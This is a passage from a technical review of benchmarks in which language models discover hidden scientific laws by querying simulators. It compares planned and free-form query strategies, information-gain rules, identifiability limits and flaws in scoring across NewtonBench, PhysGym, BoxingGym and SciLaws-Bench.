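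Results from fixed tables suggest that code is not harmful in itself. GPT-OSS-120B did much better with Xia and colleagues' code tool on the equations with invented terms, where the agent couldn't make queries and so lost none by running code. An experiment on NewtonBench in which code calls didn't count as turns would show how much of the loss comes from code using up turns that could have gone to queries.

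## Spending a query budget: planned measurements against free exploration

In NewtonBench, GPT-5 recovered 13 times as many laws as GPT-4.1 while making about a third as many queries. The number of queries evidently matters less than which queries a model makes and what it concludes from them. Several groups have therefore used a conventional program to choose the queries by calculating which measurement would be most useful.

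### What a query is worth

A solver that knows the hidden law is a single product of powers of d inputs can recover it from d + 1 exact queries, as in the gravity example, provided the inputs don't always change together. An agent that doubled both masses every time would learn the sum of their exponents but not the individual values.

If the solver doesn't know the equation's form, a query helps only when rival hypotheses predict different outputs. For example, if the outputs rise with x and level off near 3, the law could be 3x/(1 + x) or 3(1 − e^(−x)).

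| x | 3x/(1 + x) | 3(1 − e^(−x)) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.896 | 0.396 |
| 2.5 | 2.143 | 2.754 | 0.611 |
| 10 | 2.727 | 3.000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 2.970 | 3.000 | 0.030 |

If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference is a quarter of that at x = 0.1 and twelve times that at x = 2.5. One query at x = 2.5 is enough to tell the candidate equations apart. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so it would take about 2,300 queries at x = 0.1 to provide as much evidence.

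Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s, turns this into a general rule. The solver gives each hypothesis a probability and picks the query with the largest expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(M | D) − E[H(M | D, y)]

Here M is the true hypothesis, D is the data so far and y is the output of the query. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for two equally likely hypotheses and zero when one of them is certain. The last term is the average uncertainty left after seeing y. For the two laws above, a query at x = 2.5 removes almost the whole bit of uncertainty, while one at x = 0.1 removes about 0.012 bits.

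Calculating this exactly requires a probability for every hypothesis and an average over every possible output. Selection by disagreement is a simpler substitute. It picks the x at which the candidate formulas f1, ..., fK differ most, for example by the largest value of

disagreement(x) = average of |fi(x) − fj(x)| over all pairs

With two hypotheses and the same noise everywhere, both rules rank the queries identically. Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, give a short argument for the disagreement rule. If two formulas' predictions differ by δ, at least one of them must miss the true output by δ/2 or more. At x = 2.5, any output is at least 0.3 away from one of the two predictions. The argument guarantees that at least one candidate is wrong, but not that the other is right. The disagreement rule also ignores how plausible each candidate is, so a single absurd formula can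 change which query is chosen.

The best query changes as data come in, because the solver can adjust the constants in each candidate law. Suppose the true law is 3x/(1 + x) and the solver has measured it at x = 0.1 and x = 2.5. The exponential law can still fit both outputs if its constants are adjusted to give roughly 2.23(1 − e^(−1.31x)). The two candidates then differ by about 0.1 at x = 1 but by 0.5 at x = 10, so the next query should be at a large x. A program that compared the formulas with their original constants would have kept measuring around x = 2.5.

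### Explore, Then Commit

Mandve and Fernando tested planned queries on NewtonBench's bare equations, without noise. Their free-form agents chose their own queries and submitted when they liked. Their planned agents followed a protocol:

1. A program makes three to five opening queries, varying one input at a time, and gives the language model a power-law fit, as in the gravity example.
2. The model proposes up to five formulas.
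3. The program fits a scale and an offset to each formula, sets aside those that fit badly, and picks up to four new inputs from a pool of 2,048.
4. This continues for at most eight turns, or until the model submits a draft.
5. A fresh conversation receives the task, the measurements and the draft, but none of the earlier reasoning. It writes the final law and can't make any more queries.

The fresh conversation is meant to counter early commitment, although its instructions favour keeping the draft unless the measurements contradict it.

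The program picked inputs in step 3 by one of three methods. In the variance method, it rescales each formula's predictions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the whole pool, which gives values zi(x). It then gives priority to inputs with a high average of (zi(x) − z̄(x))², where z̄(x) is the mean over the formulas. In the pairwise method, it rescales the predictions in a similar way and uses the average absolute difference between pairs. Rescaling removes differences that a new constant factor could absorb. In the third method, a control, it picks inputs from the pool at random.

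Mandve and Fernando tested each approach, including the free-form agents, with and without Python, which makes eight configurations. They ran each configuration twice on all 12 laws. They used GPT-4.1-mini on the easy and medium versions and GPT-4.1 only on the medium ones, for a total of 576 trials. The table gives the results on medium laws with Python.

| Model | Choice of queries | Laws recovered, of 24 | Numerical error | Queries per trial |
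|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Free-form | 4 | 2.514 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Variance | 10 | 0.189 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Pairwise | 10 | 0.155 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Random | 9 | 0.263 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Free-form | 9 | 0.626 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Variance | 10 | 0.115 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Pairwise | 10 | 0.118 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Random | 11 | 0.213 | 9.2 |

Averaged over the three methods, GPT-4.1-mini used 8.6 queries instead of 22.5, and GPT-4.1 used 8.9 instead of 43.0. The average error fell from 2.514 to 0.202 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.626 to 0.149 for GPT-4.1. For large outputs, this means GPT-4.1-mini was off by a factor of about 1.2 instead of about 12. Without Python, the number of queries fell by even more, from 44.0 to 8.8 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 95.2 to 10.9 for GPT-4.1.

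The gains in symbolic accuracy were less consistent. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 16.7% to 40.3%, but it improved on only four of the 12 laws and got worse on one. GPT-4.1 rose from 37.5% to 43.1%, improving on two laws and staying the same on ten. These gains were not statistically significant at the 5% level in any test. On easy laws, GPT-4.1-mini with Python recovered 54.2% whether or not a program planned its queries.

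The laws that GPT-4.1-mini recovered with planning included altered versions of gravity, magnetic force, heat conduction and heat transfer, whose original forms are all products of powers. No configuration recovered the laws for damped oscillation, polarised light or the Bose-Einstein distribution, which involve a square root of a difference, a cosine and an exponential, respectively. This pattern suggests that the power-law fit in step 1 accounted for much of the success with planning.

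### Why random queries did about as well

The disagreement methods and the random control differ by at most three recovered laws out of 24, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with two runs per law. With Python, the disagreement methods had lower numerical errors on medium laws, but the random control had the lowest on easy laws.

One reason is that the methods differed only in how they chose about five of the nearly nine queries in a trial. The opening measurements, which used 3.8 queries on average, and the power-law fit were the same.

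The absence of noise also matters, because almost any random input can distinguish between candidate equations when the data are exact. At x = 0.1, for example, 3x/(1 + x) and 3(1 − e^(−x)) differ by only about 0.013, but an exact measurement there separates them as surely as one at x = 2.5.

The program also compared rough versions of the formulas, fitting only a scale and an offset and setting other unknown constants to 1. A formula with the right structure could therefore predict poorly because its exponent had not been fitted. Disagreement between these rough versions is weak evidence of where the fully fitted formulas would disagree.

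With noisy data, the choice of query matters more. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) compared several rules for choosing an extra experiment on 62 systems of differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Each rule picked from the same 11 candidates, and a fitting program then estimated the constants from data with 1% noise. The table shows the median error in the constants, relative to the error from the best of the 11 experiments.

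| Selection rule | All quantities observed | One quantity observed, 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected error in the constants | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest disagreement | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Random | 3.05 | 4.69 |

The top rule, A-optimal design, minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, which explains part of its lead over the disagreement rule. This overlap doesn't explain the large gap between the disagreement rule and random choice. The program already had the correct equations and only had to estimate their constants, so the result doesn't show how much good queries help a model find the right form.

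The savings in queries are also hard to interpret. The free-form agents could request any number of measurements at once, with a suggested limit of 20 that the program did not enforce, whereas the planned agents got at most four at a time. An agent that can request 20 measurements in one turn will probably use more than an agent limited to four, even if it chooses them equally well. Only the planned agents received the power-law fit and the fresh conversation. Mandve and Fernando say that their data can't separate these causes, and propose next testing free-form agents with the same limit of four. Without that test, the experiment shows that about nine queries can be enough for these laws, but not that a program chooses better queries than a model.

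Both models date from April 2025, and neither reasons at length before answering. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B do reason at length, and they averaged only nine and eight queries in NewtonBench without a planner. A planner may therefore not save current models many queries.

### Problems with the error score

Mandve and Fernando also audited the numerical error by recomputing all 576 scores on shared sets of 5,000 inputs. They found 13 more submissions, all for refraction, whose error scores skipped the inputs where the submission returned no number, as with the refraction law mentioned earlier. Another 15 submissions had no valid score. NewtonBench's error formula also uses absolute values, so it can't detect a wrong sign. Two submissions had errors below 0.1 even though their outputs had the wrong sign at some inputs.

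Under a stricter test, a submission passes only if it makes a prediction at every point where the law has a value and its error is at most 0.1. With Python, 59.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's planned trials passed on medium laws, compared with 25.0% of its free-form trials. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 66.7% and 54.2%. The advantage of planned trials in numerical accuracy therefore holds for these configurations, though it is modest for GPT-4.1, the stronger model.

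A submission can pass even this test with the wrong law. For one altered law of damped oscillation, the true frequency was √(k/m − b/(2m²)), where k is the spring's stiffness, m the mass and b the damping. One submission used the textbook formula, √(k/m − (b/(2m))²), and had an error below 0.001. In the middle of the input ranges, where k = 1,000, m = 1 and b = 0.1, the two formulas give 31.6220 and 31.6227. They differ by 1.3% at the corner of the ranges where k and m are lowest and b is highest. The disagreement methods would not have queried that corner, because they give a score of zero to inputs in the outer 8% of any range.

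### Where the rival formulas come from

A disagreement rule can only separate the formulas on its list, so the quality of the list matters at least as much as the rule. *LLM-AutoSciLab* builds its list with two language models. A small one proposes formulas in batches until new batches stop changing the mix of structures, or until it has made 20. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, then suggests which regions to explore. Within those regions, a program queries the inputs with the largest value of

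Δ(x) = standard deviation of log f1(x), ..., log fK(x)

PySR and a numerical fitting program refine the formulas as data accumulate. With 20 queries per task, this system recovered 67.6% of NewtonBench's bare laws.

The same paper introduces ActiveSciBench, which has 57 tasks on the speed of enzyme reactions and 45 on networks of genes that switch one another on and off. In the enzyme tasks, the agent sets seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. Only some of them affect the reaction, and the agent has to find out which. In the gene tasks, *LLM-AutoSciLab* recovered the whole network 31.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the next-best method.

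One of the enzyme baselines also chose queries by disagreement, but among a fixed list of mechanisms that researchers had written in advance.

| Symbolic accuracy on enzyme tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of mechanisms | 77.8% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 55.6% | 22.2% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fixed list did better than LLM-AutoSciLab on the easy tasks, which use standard textbook mechanisms, but solved none of the hard ones, which go beyond them. However, the percentages imply that the fixed list attempted only 38 tasks, three of them hard, while LLM-AutoSciLab attempted all 57, including 21 hard ones. On easy and medium tasks together, the fixed list solved 12 of 35 and LLM-AutoSciLab solved 11 of 36, so LLM-AutoSciLab's overall lead depends on hard tasks that the fixed list mostly did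 not attempt.

NewtonBench gives firmer evidence that a poor list of candidate formulas can do harm. The fixed-list method recovered 11.1% of the laws, while PySR recovered 24.1% from randomly chosen data. Queries that distinguish between wrong formulas may be of little use for finding the right one.

LLM-AutoSciLab's own scores may be too high. According to the paper's appendix, if a formula found partway through a run scores clearly better against the true law, the system keeps it as the final answer. A scientist who doesn't know the law could not make that check. The paper's efficiency claims are also inconsistent. According to one passage, the strongest rival methods that choose their own queries need about three times as many queries to match the system on NewtonBench, but according to another, the second-best method falls short even with five times as many.

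*Model Discovery Agent* applies information gain to the same enzyme tasks. Its language model proposes new formulas only when the current ones fit badly, while a program handles the probabilities and chooses the queries. With up to 25 measurements, the agent predicted results under new conditions more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab. In one example with 15 measurements, the true law combined saturation, an inhibitor and an exponential effect of temperature. LLM-AutoSciLab submitted a product of powers that raised temperature to the power 25.8, and its error was 0.750, compared with 0.033 for *Model Discovery Agent*. On another task, where the true law was a product of powers, LLM-AutoSciLab came closer. *Model Discovery Agent* also had an advantage because it started with a list of nine standard mechanisms, the same number as the basic families that the benchmark builds on.

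### Choosing experiments and using them

In the differential equations that Abhyankar and colleagues study, a query means choosing a starting state and recording how the system moves from there. The language model picks which operations PySR may use, PySR fits up to three candidate systems, and a program looks for a starting state from which the candidates' predicted paths diverge. On 30 systems, this recovered the right equations for 26. Abhyankar and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

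| Version | Systems recovered, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 26 |
| Random starting states | 23 |
| No language model | 23 |
| No memory of earlier attempts | 23 |
| No requirement for varied proposals | 26 |

Random starting states also led the method to drop correct equations it had already found for six systems. Still, a difference of three systems with one run each could be chance. Choosing data by how much rival equations disagree also does not guarantee success. When PySR generated the rival equations by itself and a disagreement rule chose the data, symbolic accuracy on ODEBench's 63 systems was only 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for PySR with no extra data. A rule based on PySR's prediction error reached 62.3%.

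EpiCompass, the system Yu and colleagues built to audit a model's hypotheses, lets the model choose its queries and has no formula for picking them. When Yu and colleagues removed the system's parts one after another, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on NewtonBench fell from 60.9% to 57.7% without the updates to the model's confidence in each formula, then to 54.6% without the review before the final answer, and to 47.8% when the model also stopped drafting several candidates and choosing among them. The last removal caused the largest drop, though the order of removal may have affected the size of each drop. EpiCompass's gains came from better use of the results, under the same experimental limits.

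Newer models also need less help. On the enzyme tasks, Flash-Lite without EpiCompass found a numerically accurate law in 64.2% of runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 87.7%. LLM-AutoSciLab reached 50.9% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored zero on its own. The two studies may have used different tasks and budgets, but the gap suggests that a better model can help more than a planner.

### When more queries can't help

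Some questions stay open however many queries an agent makes, because every query it can make misses the same thing. Shetty and Braga-Neto illustrate this with a standard model of a drug that a patient swallows. The concentration in the blood at time t is

y(t) = F·D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

The agent knows the dose D. The four unknowns are the rates ka and ke at which the body absorbs and removes the drug, the volume V through which it spreads, and the fraction F that reaches the blood. F and V appear only as the ratio F/V, so a patient with F = 0.6 and V = 30 has the same curve as one with F = 0.3 and V = 15.

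Their program detects such cases with a sensitivity matrix, which has a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown constant. Each entry is the rate at which the measurement changes with the constant. The column for F contains the values y/F and the column for V contains the values −y/V, so one column is a constant multiple of the other. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent columns, is therefore three instead of four.

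| Experiment | Rank, of 4 |
|---|---|
| 24 blood samples over 24 hours | 3 |
| Four times as many samples | 3 |
| Samples over 72 hours | 3 |
| Additional dose injected into a vein | 4 |

All of an injected drug reaches the blood, so F is 1 by definition and the curve gives V. Once V is known, the swallowed dose gives F. Pharmacologists use the same design.

In other cases the agent has no such experiment available. One of the ODEBench systems that Abhyankar and colleagues use is a charging capacitor, dx/dt = (c0 − x/c1)/c2. Doubling c0 and c2 while halving c1 leaves the equation unchanged. The agent can choose only the starting voltage, and no choice will distinguish the two sets of constants. A disagreement rule would keep using queries here, even though the two sets' predictions differ only by rounding errors. Shetty and Braga-Neto's program can prove before the next query that no query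 of this kind will help, so the agent knows to change the experiment or report only the combinations of constants it can measure.

Such dead ends seem to be rare in that benchmark. Of its 62 systems with constants, the initial data are enough to identify 60, and one more needs only a better starting state. Abhyankar and colleagues' symbolic score ignores constants, so even the capacitor doesn't lower an agent's score. Most failures there must have other causes, such as a poor search for the equation's form.

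Shetty and Braga-Neto also found unanswerable questions in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which models study simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics and explain what they find. In two worlds, the top explanation grade requires attributing a force to a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law, although both descriptions give identical forces in every experiment the model can run. When each model's results are averaged within each world, all 15 cases with accurate predictions of motion in these two worlds failed the explanation grade. By comparison, five of nine such cases failed in worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle every graded claim, and 14 of 22 failed in worlds where some claims required other experiments. But 11 of the 15 failures come from one world whose grading guide also describes the force incorrectly, so that mistake may explain some of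 them.

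## PhysGym and BoxingGym: varying what the model is told

A description of a system can help a model guess the formula, and it can also affect which inputs the model tries. Removing the variable names from LLM-SRBench's tables tested only the guessing, because the data were fixed. PhysGym and BoxingGym, both from 2025, vary the description while keeping the hidden law the same, and they let the model choose its own data. Their results seem to conflict, since the fullest description roughly doubled the success rate in PhysGym, while descriptions made little difference in BoxingGym.

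### One problem at four levels

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 written physics problems into hidden laws with an average of 4.7 inputs. Two-fifths of the problems are about mechanics and a third are about electricity. The model can make up to 100 queries. On each turn it submits some queries and its current formula, and once per run it can check whether its formula is correct. A formula counts as correct if either a computer algebra program or a language model classifies it as equivalent to the hidden law.

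Each problem comes in four versions. Level 1 gives the full text of the problem, Level 2 removes the text, Level 3 also removes the descriptions of the variables, and Level 4 replaces their names with numbers. One of the problems describes an electric field and asks for the density of charge σ on a flat disc that would produce it. The hidden law is

σ = 2·ε0·E0·a / √(a² − r²)

where r is the distance from the centre, a is a length that sets the shape of the field, E0 is the field strength near the centre and ε0 is a physical constant.

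| Level | Problem text | How the prompt presents r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | r, the distance from the origin | Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved it |
| 2 | "Unknown context" | r, the distance from the origin | Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved it |
| 3 | "Unknown context" | r, with a meaningless description | No model solved it |
| 4 | "Unknown context" | A numbered variable | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, Flash and o4-mini did not |

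At Level 2, Flash produced almost the whole law before making a query. Its formula, ε0·E0·a/√(a² − r²), combined an argument from units that σ should be proportional to ε0·E0 with a guess that the variables described a charged disc. The formula lacked only a factor of 2, which a single measurement can supply.

At Level 3, after 20 queries, Flash submitted (8/√3)·ε0·E0·√(0.2·r/a + 0.15). Chen and colleagues suggest that the familiar variable names biased the models towards formulas that depend on the ratio of r to a. But the true law also depends only on that ratio, since it equals 2·ε0·E0/√(1 − (r/a)²). The choice of queries is a likelier cause of the failure, as a comparison of the two formulas suggests:

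| r/a | Hidden law, with ε0 = E0 = 1 | Flash's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.066 | 2.066 |
| 0.5 | 2.309 | 2.309 |
| 0.9 | 4.588 | 2.653 |

Flash's formula is exactly right at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 and wrong at all others, so Flash had probably measured only those two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed formula, submitted after 33 queries, is also exactly right at ratios of 1/3 and 1/2. The models would have learned nothing new about the ratio's effect by measuring the same ratio again with different values of r and a.

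At Level 4, Flash submitted 2·a/√(a² − 1) after 16 queries, using the numbered name for a. This is the hidden law with the other three inputs set to 1. Flash found the full law when Chen and colleagues let it continue to 26 queries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed only 14 to find it.

### Success rates and queries used

The table shows results for the three main models, all from 2025. The last two columns give the average number of queries in successful runs.

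| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Queries, Level 1 | Queries, Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.9% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 12.4% | 7.5 | 10.9 |

Flash and o4-mini reasoned at length before answering, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The problem text and variable descriptions barely helped Claude, but its number of successes fell by nearly half when the variable names were removed.

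The description mattered most for laws with many inputs. With four to six inputs, success barely fell when numbers replaced the names, but with seven to nine, success fell sharply. Flash and o4-mini solved problems with ten or more inputs only at Level 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend on prior knowledge for complex problems because they cannot design effective experiments.

Another explanation is that Level 1 doesn't require experiments. The problems come with enough text for a physicist to derive the answer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deduction could in theory solve them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this explanation, since it did much better than Flash at Levels 1 and 2, where physics knowledge could help, but about the same at Levels 3 and 4. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) credits PhysGym with cleanly separating prior knowledge from discovery ability, but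 a clean separation would also require a test in which the model sees the text and makes no queries.

This objection applies less to the step from Level 2 to Level 3, because both levels omit the problem text. Flash solved 13 fewer problems at Level 3 than at Level 2, and o4-mini solved nine fewer. Even without that text, as the charged disc shows, units and variable descriptions can be enough to suggest nearly the whole formula.

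Successful runs used only a fraction of the 100 queries, and the models proposed about two different formulas or fewer on average. The average query counts probably understate how many more queries a problem needs without its description, because the problems solved at Level 4 tend to be the easier ones.

### Problems solved only with less information

Some problems went the other way. For example, three problems were solved at Levels 2, 3 and 4 but not at Level 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that models don't use prior knowledge consistently and that it can hold back their exploration. They report no repeated runs, however, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem about half the time at every level will sometimes fail only at Level 1.

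Their main example is a charged ball on a spring inside a rotating tube, which Flash and o4-mini solved only at Levels 3 and 4. The hidden law for the rotation speed is

ω = 4·√(13·k·q·Q / (23·m·L³))

where k is Coulomb's constant, q and Q are charges, m is the ball's mass and L is a length. Chen and colleagues print Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed answers at the two higher levels. At Level 1 it submitted 3·√(kqQ/(mL³)), and at Level 2 it submitted the same formula with 3.0072 in place of 3. The true constant, 4·√(13/23), is 3.00724. The Level 2 answer therefore has the right structure and is accurate to about one part in 80,000. NewtonBench's judge, which ignores such constants, would have accepted both answers.

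In this problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose realistic inputs, such as charges of a millionth of a coulomb and values of k near 9 billion. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that prior knowledge narrowed its exploration. Prior knowledge did affect the queries, but they were still good enough to reveal the law. The example illustrates how exactly a constant has to match more than it illustrates any harm from prior knowledge.

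### BoxingGym: noisy systems and ten queries

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ten probabilistic models from fields such as psychology, ecology and medicine. The same query can return different outputs, and most of the constants are drawn at random. In one system, a person chooses between a reward now and a larger reward dR in D days. The person values the later reward at dR/(1 + k·D), where k measures impatience, and usually picks the reward they value more. The agent sets both rewards and the delay, and sees only the choice. In another, each person has a probability of 1 − e^(−θt) of being infected with a disease by time t, and the agent chooses when to count the infected.

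After at most ten queries, the agent predicts new outputs. Gandhi and colleagues also score each query by its expected information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the system's unknown constants. Planning programs use the same measure to choose queries. Suppose the infection rate θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and the agent checks whether one person is infected at time t. At t = 1, the probability of infection is 39% under the lower rate and 86% under the higher one, and the expected gain is about 0.18 bits. At t = 0.01 almost nobody is infected under either rate, and at t = 10 almost everybody is, so the expected gain at either time is only about 0.003 bits. The agent's regret is the gap between the expected gain from its query and the highest expected gain among 100 random queries.

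This score assumes that the form of the law is known and only its constants are unknown. A query that scores badly might still help an agent that is working out the form. Lower regret also didn't always mean better predictions. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of six models, but Qwen-2.5-32B predicted well in some systems despite higher regret. Still, queries with a high expected gain can be very useful to a program that fits the formulas. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one that measures the gain over both rival formulas and their constants. On five BoxingGym systems, its final error was 0.0101, compared with 0.0570 for random queries.

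To test understanding, the agent also writes a short explanation for a second model, always GPT-4o, which must make predictions without querying the system. When GPT-4o also wrote the explanations, the second model predicted the growth of a falcon population about as accurately as the first, but the explanations failed badly on the task of locating hidden signal sources. For a system about students' test answers, the explanation printed in the paper mostly lists which students got which questions right and gives no rule for predicting the rest. A low score on this test can come from a poor explanation or from the second model's failure to make accurate predictions from a good one.

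### With and without the description

Gandhi and colleagues ran eight of the systems with and without a description of the subject. Without it, the agent might be told only that it receives three values. The table gives GPT-4o's standardised error over five runs. An error of zero is no better than always guessing the average output expected in advance, and negative values are better.

| System | No queries, described | No queries, undescribed | Ten queries, described | Ten queries, undescribed |
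|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed rewards | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Signal sources | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Spread of infection | 0.54 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
| Test answers | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Length of dugongs | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Falcon population | 1.95 | 1.30 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Survival after surgery | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.31 | −0.42 |

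Gandhi and colleagues report that the models they tested often performed better without the description, but GPT-4o's figures don't clearly show that. After ten queries, the description had helped in four systems, hurt in three and made no difference in one. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

Box's Apprentice, a version of GPT-4o that writes and fits a statistical model, did better with the description in four of seven systems and worse in three. Overall, it was no more accurate than GPT-4o alone, because it tended to fit formulas that were too simple. For the falcons, where the logarithm of the expected population is a cubic function of time, it fitted a straight line.

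### Do descriptions guide the search or distract from the data?

Prior knowledge may help by narrowing the search to plausible formulas and useful queries. The clearest support is a PhysGym problem that every model solved only at Level 1. Light of energy E hits a mirror of mass m that is already moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the output is the mirror's new speed. If the mirror starts at half the speed of light, 1,000 joules per kilogram changes its speed by about 10⁻¹⁴ of the speed of light, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 of the speed of light takes about 10¹⁵ joules per kilogram. An agent needs some idea of the physics to try such an extreme input. At Level 2, Gemini's first queries used far too little energy, so the output always seemed to equal the starting speed, and the model kept returning to that hypothesis.

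Prior knowledge may also do harm by making the model rely less on its data. Gandhi and colleagues describe runs in which the model assumed that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin and kept assuming this after more queries. In PhysGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's formulas fitted its own measurements worse when it was told more about the problem. *SlowLab* (2026) notes that Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that language models choosing experiments in genetics and molecular design were insensitive to experimental feedback.

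PhysGym's prompt may add to the problem by encouraging the model to start from the variable names. Its worked example is a spring with force F and stiffness k, and the sample answer proposes the formula F/k before there are any measurements.

GPT-4o's poor results on the delayed-reward system don't fit the idea of a distracting prior. With the description, its error rose from 0.32 before any queries to 0.87 after ten. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means the model gave too much weight to a few noisy choices, whereas a distracting prior would have led it to give them too little.

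The two benchmarks also differ in how much a description can reveal. A PhysGym description can determine the entire formula, and the outputs are exact, whereas a BoxingGym description suggests a kind of formula and the model has to estimate the constants from noisy data. BoxingGym also limited responses to 512 or 1,024 tokens, which left less room to reason than the 50,000 that PhysGym allowed Flash and o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both studies, and its small gains from PhysGym's fuller descriptions suggest that a model needs to reason at length to benefit from them. The descriptions in both benchmarks are true, so neither benchmark shows what happens when a description points to the wrong law, as NewtonBench's do.

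No one seems to have repeated either comparison with 2026 models. *Model Discovery Agent* used Claude Opus 4.7 on BoxingGym with descriptions, and Yuh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 without them, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to compare.

A newer experiment shows that noisy data can be a problem even when no description distracts the model. Yuh and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 twenty random measurements from a BoxingGym system and twelve candidate formulas, one of them correct, with all names and descriptions removed. The model picked the correct formula in 5 of 27 runs. A program picked it in 17 by scoring each formula on how well it explained the data, averaged over plausible values of its constants. On NewtonBench's laws, the model did better than the program, choosing correctly in 63 of 70 runs to the program's 55. Opus 5.5 therefore probably struggles on BoxingGym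 because it judges noisy evidence poorly, which may also explain some of the failures that Gandhi and colleagues attributed to prior knowledge.

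## SciLaws-Bench: new terms added to published laws

PhysGym and BoxingGym vary how much they tell a model about a system. SciLaws-Bench always describes the system truthfully, but in half of its tasks the hidden law is a formula from the research literature with new structure added, so the description can help a model find only part of the law. Yiming Huang, Ziche Liu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. Its 118 problems span six fields, from astronomy to the social sciences, and draw on 381 papers and about 8 million real measurements. The fourteen models tested usually found the published part of a law but seldom the whole law, and having memorized the published formula didn't help them find the rest.

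### Two settings for each problem

In the Real setting, the model gets a fixed table of real measurements and tries to beat the formulas that scientists have published for them. Its score for fit compares errors on held-out data:

fit score = 1 − ½ · (error of the submission / error of the best published formula)

A tie scores 0.5, half the error scores 0.75, and twice the error or more scores 0. Real measurements contain noise that no formula can predict, so a score near 1 is impossible on many problems. A separate validity score is the share of checks that the formula passes. These checks come from the source papers and include, for example, that the output never goes negative or that it levels off at high pressure. A submission that hides a lookup table or too many fitted constants gets a validity score of zero.

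In the Parallel setting, the model starts with no data and queries a simulator. Huang and colleagues built each simulator as follows.

1. Several language-model agents proposed variants of a published formula. One variant of a law for earthquake shaking adds a term for the energy that the ground absorbs with distance.
2. Huang and colleagues screened out variants that fitted the real data badly or broke the scientific requirements. A judge model then chose one of the rest for its plausibility and simplicity.
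3. A program fitted the chosen law's constants to the real data.
4. For each query, the simulator calculates the law's output and adds a random error, drawn from the errors that the law made on similar real measurements.

Where the real errors were too large, the program shrank them until their standard deviation was at most a third of that of the law's outputs. The model gets ten rounds of queries. In each round, it can query up to a tenth as many distinct inputs as the original table had rows, or ten if that is more, and measure each input up to three times. For a table of 200 rows, that allows 200 inputs and 600 measurements in total, far more than BoxingGym's ten.

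The altered textbook laws of Zheng and colleagues make the remembered formula wrong, whereas here it is usually a good start. The scoring reflects this by giving partial credit for the published form:

| Structure score | What the submission contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or code that doesn't run |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published form |
| 0.75 | The published form and most of the added terms |
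| 1 | The full hidden law |

GPT-5.4-mini scores each submission by comparing its code with the hidden law. It accepts algebraic rearrangements but takes off marks for a missing term, even if the predictions are close.

In 66 of the problems, one formula with one set of constants covers all the data. In the other 52, the data come in groups, such as different crystals, and the model must find a single formula whose constants can be refitted for each group.

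### The Keeling curve in both settings

The Keeling curve is the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, since 1958. It rises over the years and swings up and down with the seasons. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, describes such records with a quadratic trend plus four pairs of sine and cosine waves that repeat every year or fraction of a year.

In the Real setting, the baseline is a formula from NOAA. GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with three pairs of waves and scored 0.78, meaning its error was 44% of the NOAA formula's.

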